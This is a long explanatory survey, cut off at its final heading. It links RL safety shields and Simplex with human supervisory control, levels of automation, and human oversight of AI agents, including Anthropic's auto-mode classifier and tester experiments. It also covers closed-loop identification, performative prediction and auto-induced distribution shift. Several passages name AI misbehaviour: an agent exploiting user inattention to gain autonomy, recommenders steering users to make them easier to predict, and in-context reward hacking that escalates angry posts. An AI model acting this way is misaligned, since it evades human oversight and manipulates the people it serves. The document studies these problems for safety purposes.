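In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) replace the circuit with a learning agent. The designer supplies an abstraction of the environment and a safety specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The abstraction is a simplified finite model that must include everything the real environment can do, but may also include things it never does. A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a safety game and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.

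### The water tank

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose heater uses an amount of energy that depends on the water level. The agent does not know how, and has to learn when to open the inflow valve. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. In whole litres, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 per second with the valve open and falls by 0 or 1 with it closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The rule for closing is

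G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step".

The game has 602 states, which record the level and whether the valve is free to move. Levels from 1 to 99 are safe. The computation works backwards from the unsafe levels and removes every state from which the environment could force a violation:

| Valve position | Levels removed in round 1 | Levels removed in round 2 |
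|---|---|---|
| closed for 2 more seconds | 1 | 2 |
| closed for 1 more second | 1 | none |
| open for 2 more seconds | 98, 99 | 96, 97 |
| open for 1 more second | 98, 99 | none |
| free to move | none | none |

The first round removes the states at level 1 in which the valve has to stay closed, because the tank could be empty a second later. The second round removes level 2 with two seconds to go, because the level could fall to 1 with one second to go, a state the first round removed. A third round removes nothing, so the computation stops.

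The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a removed state. If the agent closes the valve at level 4, the level a second later is at least 3, which is safe, but if it closes the valve at level 3, the level could fall to 2. The shield therefore blocks closing below 4. It likewise blocks opening above 93, because from 94 the level could reach 96 with two seconds still to go. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits.

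### The learner inside the loop

A shield can act before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, as filters that use barrier functions do. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. As with barrier filters, though, the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. Training can assign an unsafe action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. Neither guarantees that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

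They also showed that convergence proofs still hold with a shield. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here, provided the agent can observe the shield's state. Watkins's condition for Q-learning then covers only the actions the shield allows, so the agent no longer has to try the destructive ones.

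Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| robot in two grid worlds, avoiding walls, bombs and another robot | 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds | only agents without a shield earned negative rewards |
| car driving around a block | 2 seconds | the shielded car never crashed; the other was still crashing when training ended |
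| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | not reported | no violations, and no change in the score |
| water tank | under 1 second | both agents found an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |

Shielded agents often learned faster because they spent no training time on disasters, but in the larger grid world only one version found the best path. Its agent ranked three actions at each step, the shield took the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the others. The *Seaquest* agent learned from screen images, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. A shield can thus be much simpler than the agent it protects. The grid-world shields used exact models of the environment, so those tests could not show the effect of an inaccurate model.

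### How close the two constructions are

| | Supervisory control | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among the permitted options | the plant | the learning agent |
| Outside the designer's control | uncontrollable events | the environment's moves |
| Order of moves | none | environment and agent take turns |
| Specification | automaton | temporal logic, which a program translates into an automaton |
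| Requirement | safety, and the ability to finish the task | safety only |
| Solution | least restrictive supervisor | least restrictive shield for the given abstraction |

Supervisor synthesis and shield synthesis both work by repeatedly removing states from which uncontrolled events can force a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have "minimum interference", which corresponds to Ramadge and Wonham's requirement that a supervisor be as permissive as possible. Reactive synthesis does not usually offer a most permissive controller. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a controller that must grant a request again and again, with no deadline. Any finite controller has some longest delay, and another controller that waits one step longer is also correct, so no finite controller permits every correct behavior. Shields avoid this problem because they enforce only safety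 rules, and an agent always breaks a safety rule at a definite moment.

The order of moves matters in practice. When the tank is at level 1 and the valve is free to open, the shield allows the agent only to open it, and in the game, the valve always opens before the level changes again. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) states that in supervisory control, "the environment may win all races". If changes in the water level were uncontrollable events, the tank could run dry before the valve opened, even though the supervisor permitted it to open, so Ramadge and Wonham's method would remove every state. Wonham and colleagues reply that engineers can model forced actions within the theory when needed.

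Supervisory control has an advantage over shields when the task must be finished. A shield could keep a delivery robot safe and satisfy the specification by allowing it only to stand still. A non-blocking supervisor must keep some route to the destination open, although it cannot make the robot take it.

### Whether shields came from supervisory control

The reference lists suggest that shields came from formal verification. Bloem and colleagues cite 20 works, including Church's work and later research on synthesis and model checking (the automatic checking of a design against a specification), but nothing by Ramadge or Wonham. The 2017 version of the shielding paper cites 24 works, also with nothing by either of them.

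However, at least one of the six people who brought shields to reinforcement learning already knew Ramadge and Wonham's theory in detail. Rüdiger Ehlers co-wrote both the shielding paper and the comparison of supervisory control with reactive synthesis, which had appeared the year before. The two fields are best described as having a common origin, because both took their automata from the same body of computer science. Wonham and colleagues also acknowledge that the computer scientists André Arnold and Maurice Nivat had anticipated parts of the theory in 1980, and that the two groups learned of each other's work only in 1992.

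Another precursor of shields is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Neither shield paper cites it. Simplex runs a complex, high-performance controller alongside a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the plant. In the earlier example with the weak actuator, the simple controller can recover from any gap below 5. In the worst case, the complex controller pushes the wrong way and turns a gap of *x* into 1.2*x* + 1, so the monitor has to switch by the time the gap reaches about 3.3.

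Simplex needs only one reliable fallback and a region in which it works, whereas a shield requires a search over all possible responses. Simplex is therefore usually more cautious, but it works better with continuous plants. The backup filter that Yun and colleagues tested on a simulated quadrotor in 2026 uses the same design, with a learned policy as the fallback.

### Scale and wrong abstractions

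The program that Bloem and colleagues wrote for circuits took 0.1 seconds on one specification with 12 states, but it had not finished after an hour on another with 12 states and more outputs, or on one with 23 states. They expected this to matter little in practice, since critical rules are usually few and simple. Shields for learning agents use an easier construction, but their size still grows with the size of the abstraction. The game for a single shield coordinating ten water tanks could have about 600¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁷, states.

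Researchers have tried to avoid building the whole game in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses only the states the agent could soon reach, while the agent is running. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also computes shields in real time, for groups of agents. The 2025 work on discrete-event control divides the problem into smaller parts, which both older fields had already explored. It notes that the requirement to finish the task leads to harder games than reactive synthesis normally solves, so adding this requirement to shields would make them harder to scale.

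Strict shields also fail in the many environments where every action carries some risk, because no action counts as safe. The probabilistic shields that Nils Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 estimate the chance that each action leads to a violation within a set number of steps, and block actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. This makes shields usable in more environments, but they no longer rule out accidents.

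All these guarantees depend on the abstraction. Suppose the inflow to the water tank can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at level 93, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102 litres. Allowing for the faster inflow in the design would have given a limit of 90, with very little loss.

The shield also permits every action once the environment does something its abstraction rules out. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, the agent wins automatically at that point, since the proof covers only environments that match the abstraction. This is mathematically sound but the wrong response for a physical plant, because the violation is evidence that the model is wrong. A Simplex monitor could use the same evidence as a reason to switch to its fallback.

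Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs some model of the danger, which they consider unavoidable. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) reduces the designer's work by learning the automaton from the agent's experience during training. The agent then avoids repeating many of its mistakes, but the learned model cannot protect against a danger the agent has never met.

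## Human supervisory control and the oversight of AI agents

For dangers that no shield covers, designers usually rely on a person to notice the problem and step in. Control engineers call this human supervisory control. An automatic system makes the moment-to-moment decisions, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and can override it. (In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, by contrast, the supervisor is itself automatic.)

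Much of the early work on supervisory control involved robots on the sea floor, where divers risked their lives and manned submersibles were expensive. At MIT in the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was building a robot arm that could unscrew a nut. The operator guided the arm to the nut once. The computer then gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the arm met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the computer repeated the cycle. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. The computer ran a fast closed loop inside the operator's slower one.

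### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Later researchers usually quote a condensed version:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help |
| 2 | lists all the options |
| 3 | narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | recommends one |
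| 5 | carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the supervisor is distracted, because a level 5 system does nothing until the person responds, while a level 6 system acts unless the person objects in time.

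A single level of automation cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a job and leaves others to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore give a separate level to each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent might search a company's files, summarise what it finds, recommend a command and wait for permission to run it. Such an agent is highly automated in the first two stages and much less so in the last.

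They advised designers to choose the levels by their likely effects on people, mainly on workload, skill, situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and is likely to do next) and complacency (checking too little because the automation usually works). Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that such effects are hard to avoid, because a designer who considers operators unreliable still leaves them the tasks that the designer could not automate. Operators must watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes them worse at both.

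Operators need practice to take over from automation. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. On the earlier plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), an operator who corrects by 2.3 times the gap, instead of 0.7 times, turns a gap of 10 into −11 and then 12.1. Someone who has only watched the automation for years may have lost this skill, and the plant is likely to be behaving unusually when they have to step in.

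Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation.

Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

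Bainbridge argued that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", and her most serious objection applies even to a supervisor who never tires. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good basis for judging those decisions and cannot check them as fast as the computer makes them. Wiener had already raised the problem of speed.

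She also suggested remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should shut itself down. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training operators.

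*Ironies of Automation* appeared in 1983 in *Automatica*, a leading control journal, so the control literature covered the difficulties of human oversight well before anyone built AI agents. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year, reported that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

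### New levels for AI agents

AI researchers have proposed several scales of their own. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Each level has its own risks, such as loss of skill when people use AI as a tool and excessive trust when they use it as a consultant. The September 2025 version cites Sheridan's 1978 work and the four-stage model, but criticises them for describing how much control a designer hands to the computer rather than how people and AI interact.

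*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column of the table gives an approximate match with the 1978 scale.

| User's role | What the user does | Nearest levels of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| operator | plans the work and calls on the agent for help | 2 to 5 |
| collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | no single level |
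| consultant | comments on plans and results, but may be unable to take over | 5 for the plan, 7 for most steps |
| approver | approves risky actions and helps when the agent is stuck | 5 for risky actions, 7 for the rest |
| observer | reads logs and can switch the agent off | 7 or 8 |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, since a very capable agent can still ask before every step. They propose certificates stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first test it without help, then let a user do more and more until the agent reaches a required success rate.

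The paper cites none of Sheridan, Verplank, Parasuraman, Wickens or Bainbridge among its 44 references. It does cite *Levels of AGI*, so the idea of levels may have reached it indirectly. It leaves open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", which resembles Bainbridge's problem of operators who copied down numbers without noticing them. It also asks how a misaligned agent might exploit a user's inattention to gain more autonomy. Bainbridge had no reason to consider this, because her automatic controllers did not try to influence their operators.

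Other papers cite the older work. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from Sheridan and Verplank through the four-stage model, then adopts the five user roles.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It does not set levels of automation. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act cites no research, but it takes this term from the study of human-automation interaction. Awareness is a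 weak remedy, however, because even highly motivated people could not stay vigilant for more than about half an hour.

### Whether a single scale misleads

Critics in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, object that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) explicitly assumes this trade-off, stating that the more autonomous a system is, the more people "cede human control". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control, a view Morris and colleagues cite. Anti-lock brakes, for example, regulate brake pressure faster than any driver could, which lets the driver steer better.

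Another objection is that the levels do not predict what people will do. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that researchers should move from artificial laboratory tasks to real workplace problems.

Laboratory results also show that the effects of automation depend on which function a designer automates. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested thirty people on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with occasional automation failures. Automating the execution of decisions improved performance most while the automation worked, but it made recovery harder after a failure. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone, so a middle level of automation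 is not always a safe compromise.

The same experiment also supports using levels, because it tested arrangements that designers overlook when they assign each task entirely to a person or a machine. Regulators can also refer to levels, as they can with the standard levels of driving automation for cars. Levels are most useful when designers assign them to particular functions or actions. A coding agent might read files at level 8, edit them at level 7 and delete them at level 5, and an average of the three would not show the level for deletions.

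### How people oversee agents in practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, so people must also supervise it while it works. Recent experiments suggest that people struggle with both.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a log of every action. Of the completed attempts, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 lists of a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices.

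In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The four stages help explain this failure. The participant had full control over the action but relied on the agent for information about what it had done, so being able to approve or correct the action was of little help.

After trying three ways of summarising the log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but were barely more accurate at judging the agent's answers. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. Still, a designer who measured only speed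 and confidence would have concluded that the interface worked.

Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways also applies to coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, which cites her paper, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a defect. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is the loss of skill Bainbridge had described in plant operators.

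The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask permission before each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the study, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. Part of the change may come from users learning to alter the default settings.

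In August 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Code's permission requests with "auto mode" for many customers. In this mode, a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky, and blocks those it labels risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

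To test human review directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

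The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these. Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. However, the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent is hard to judge without an overall rate of false alarms, which Anthropic does not give.

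Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

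*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight research is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so less is known about how developers supervise agents in their daily work. Better statistics would not remove this limitation.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots have a formula for how many one person can manage, called the fan-out:

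fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If an agent runs unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the person can attend to 15 others while it runs. The fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 30/2 + 1 = 16.

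This is an upper limit, because 16 agents at 2 minutes each take up the whole 32-minute cycle, leaving the supervisor no time to rest or investigate anything unusual. The limit also assumes that the agents need help one after another. If the running and interaction times instead follow exponential distributions with the same averages, requests queue. On average, an agent then waits more than five minutes for its two minutes of attention, and only about 13 of the 16 are running.

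Careless supervision also inflates the fan-out. Someone who approves each agent's work in 15 seconds without reading it could handle 121 agents according to the same formula. The result is meaningful only if the interaction time is long enough to find and correct the agent's errors.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform. If all of them ran at once and each needed two minutes of attention after every 30 minutes of running, they would occupy 1,875 people full time. For 100 people to do the same job, each would have to supervise 300 agents, and each agent would have to run for about ten hours between two-minute checks.

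By this arithmetic, a small staff could not give 30,000 active agents the attention assumed in the example. Oversight on that scale has to rely on sampling, automatic monitoring or long periods without human attention. The comparison does not show that Anthropic's agents lack supervision, because a count of agents does not show how many need attention at once or how long each can safely run alone. Classifiers or other agents may check much of their work, and people may review only the finished product.

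The two-minute figure may also be too low on the occasions that matter most. If a supervisor needs 15 minutes to understand what an agent has been doing, which is the low end of Bainbridge's range for plant operators, the fan-out falls from 16 to 3.

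## Closed-loop identification, performative prediction and auto-induced distribution shift

Supervisors and the engineers who redesign a system's controller both judge the system by the data it produces, but the controller shapes that data. Control engineers ran into this problem in closed-loop identification, which means estimating a model of a plant while a controller is acting on it. Machine learning researchers ran into a related problem when their models began to change the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

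### What the data from a running loop leave out

Engineers often cannot switch a controller off to run an experiment, because the plant would become unsafe or production would suffer. In economic and biological systems, the feedback may be part of the system itself. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, wrote that there had been "some confusion" about whether identification could succeed under feedback, because certain common methods fail in that setting.

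Take the plant

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t)

under the policy u = −0.8y. Substituting gives y(t+1) = (a − 0.8b)y(t), so the data reveal only the combination a − 0.8b. If the output halves at every step, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 fit the data perfectly, but so do a = 0.7 and b = 0.25. Collecting more data under the same policy does not help, and neither does knowing that the gain is 0.8. The same ambiguity lies behind Simchowitz and Foster's limit on regret.

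A wrong pair of values does no harm until someone uses it to design a new controller. The pair a = 0.54 and b = 0.05 also fits the data, and an engineer who believed it would calculate that u = −10.8y brings the output to zero in one step. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, that policy multiplies the output by −4.5 at every step.

Methods that look only for correlations between input and output can do even worse. Under this policy every reading satisfies u = −0.8y, so such a method returns y = −1.25u, the inverse of the controller, for any plant. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, the conference version of their article, add that engineers cannot always detect the problem afterwards. With a fixed linear controller and no added signal, a family of more complicated plants would have produced the same data, so the engineer needs to know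 in advance how complicated the plant is.

### Making the data informative

One remedy is to change the controller. With a gain of 0.4, the output is multiplied by 0.7 at each step if (a, b) is (0.9, 0.5), and by 0.6 if it is (0.7, 0.25). An engineer who observes 0.7 can combine a − 0.4b = 0.7 with the earlier equation, a − 0.8b = 0.5, and the only solution is (0.9, 0.5). Gustavsson and colleagues show that two suitably different controllers are enough for a plant with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. By their formula, a plant with two inputs and one output needs at least three.

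Another remedy is to add an independent varying signal to the input, much like the probing inputs of dual control. If every input has its own added signal, a suitable method can identify the plant under any of the linear feedback rules they consider. Sometimes a more complicated controller is sufficient by itself. Under u(t) = −0.8y(t−1), the output follows

y(t+1) = ay(t) − 0.8by(t−1)

and the engineer can estimate the two coefficients separately. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out exactly when a fixed controller without added signals is enough.

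Feedback can even make an experiment more accurate. Suppose the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, random noise of variance 1 disturbs the plant, and the output variance must not exceed 2. Without control, the noise alone produces an output variance of about 5.3, which rules out any open-loop experiment. The engineer can add a test signal of variance 2 under u = −0.8y, or of variance 4 under u = −1.8y, which completely cancels the effect of the previous output.

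Gustavsson and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use feedback to reduce the output variance as much as possible, then add a test signal that uses up the remaining tolerance. They proved the advantage only for a simple class of plants, but thought it plausible in general. But calculating the best controller requires the model that the experiment is meant to provide. In practice, engineers can estimate a model, redesign the controller, and repeat the process with the new data. One strategy in the survey begins with a simple controller and makes it more complex after each experiment, until the model is reasonable.

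### Predictions that change the outcome

These remedies assume that the plant stays the same when the controller changes, which is often false when the plant includes people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

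They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point *z*, two kinds of model are of interest:

stable: θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ)

optimal: θₒ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate model is evaluated after people have reacted to it.

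Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a video platform. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group of viewers and 40 per cent of another would click on a video if left alone. The platform promotes the video according to its prediction, which shifts the share who click by 0.3 times the gap between the prediction and 50 per cent. For the first group, the results are:

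| Model | Predicted share | Actual share | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores its own influence | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model overestimates clicks by 7.5 percentage points but still has the lowest error, because it pushes viewers further from an even split, which makes them easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this "steering", as opposed to learning.

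The stable model's data does not reveal the model's influence, because the model predicts that 64.3 per cent of viewers will click and 64.3 per cent do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The platform is in the same position as the engineer whose wrong pair of coefficients fits perfectly under the current controller, and the same solution is available. If the platform deliberately deploys a prediction of 50 per cent, only 60 per cent of viewers click, and the drop from 64.3 per cent reveals the influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists bandit algorithms, which learn by trying different options, among the methods for finding the optimal model.

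### Retraining as a loop with a gain

Suppose a quantity has a mean of 10 plus half the published prediction. A company predicts 0, observes a mean of 10, and retrains to predict 10. Further retraining gives predictions of 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. The distance from 20 halves each round, just as the gap did in the plant under u = −0.7x. If the mean were 10 plus 1.5 times the prediction, the predictions would be 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, growing without limit.

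Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the model. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data, and the strong convexity constant γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio in the example is 0.5, which is the factor by which the distance shrinks.

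In control terms, εβ/γ is an upper limit on the gain of a loop in which the model changes the data and retraining on the new data changes the model. Like the small-gain theorem, the condition guards against the worst case. For any β and γ, Perdomo and colleagues can construct a case with a ratio of 1 or more in which retraining never converges, but a particular system with such a ratio may still converge. They simulated loan applicants who alter details such as their number of open credit lines to look more creditworthy. The simulation used 18,357 real credit records and an invented rule for how applicants react. Retraining that takes one small step at a time converged when applicants reacted weakly, even though every setting was outside the theoretical guarantee for that method.

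Retraining can fail to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy, so that the share who use it is 1 minus the predicted share. If the forecast is 0.8, the observed share is 0.2. Retraining then changes the forecast to 0.2, which produces a share of 0.8, and the cycle repeats, although a forecast of 0.5 would come true. A control engineer would lower the gain, for example by moving the forecast only halfway towards each new observation, which takes it from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step.

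The convergence condition limits how sensitive people's reactions are to the predictive model, whatever their reasons for reacting. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts this approach with models that derive people's reactions from what they want. A limit on sensitivity covers more situations, but someone still has to measure the sensitivity, and it may change when people learn how the predictive model works.

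### Learners that change their own data

Ordinary retraining does not optimize for steering the data, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Other training methods can produce steering by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its predictions, or it can change its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience may be present but hidden, meaning that the algorithm learns as if the incentive did not exist.

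Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all variation from the first at the next step. If the first number has a variance of 1, this raises the learner's error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step.

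The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to optimize only the immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has started giving up immediate reward to improve its future inputs, as a recommender would if it reshaped its audience.

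Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learners learn. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed, although their objective had not changed. One likely reason is that selection works over a longer period than a single step, so learners that had cooperated earlier scored better and were copied more often.

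Q-learning sometimes failed even without meta-learning. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, even though it was set to give future rewards no weight. The cause is again data from a closed loop. The agent does not observe its previous action, which is usually the same as its current one. Rewards are therefore mostly −0.5 during a spell of defecting and mostly 0 during a spell of cooperating, which can hide that defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. If each action were independent of the previous ones, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. These failures occurred only with a starting point that the researchers had chosen, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

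Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. Any benefit from changing an environment then goes to the next learner placed there. This breaks the path from a learner's actions to its own later data, and it reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training. In small populations with replacement at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

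Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing a topic increases a simulated user's interest in it, and users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies became so different that the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. They built the shift into the simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality", so the results do not show how much real recommenders change their users.

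### Feedback loops in language models

A language model can enter a feedback loop without further training, because its prompt may contain the results of its earlier outputs. In-context reward hacking occurs when the model uses these results to raise its score in a way its user does not want. Suppose an agent is asked to get more replies to a company's posts and sees the reply counts before writing each new one. If angry posts get more replies, each new post may be angrier than the last and the audience may change as well, neither of which would show up in a test of the first post alone.

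Pan and colleagues (2024) attribute in-context reward hacking to feedback loops of this kind. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites their paper and argues that in-context reinforcement learning can make otherwise honest models hack their rewards.

Training models on text that earlier models wrote creates a slower loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that doing this repeatedly can lose part of the range of the original data, a problem known as model collapse. It also connects its results on retraining language models to the theory of stable points.

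### Controllers that change their plant

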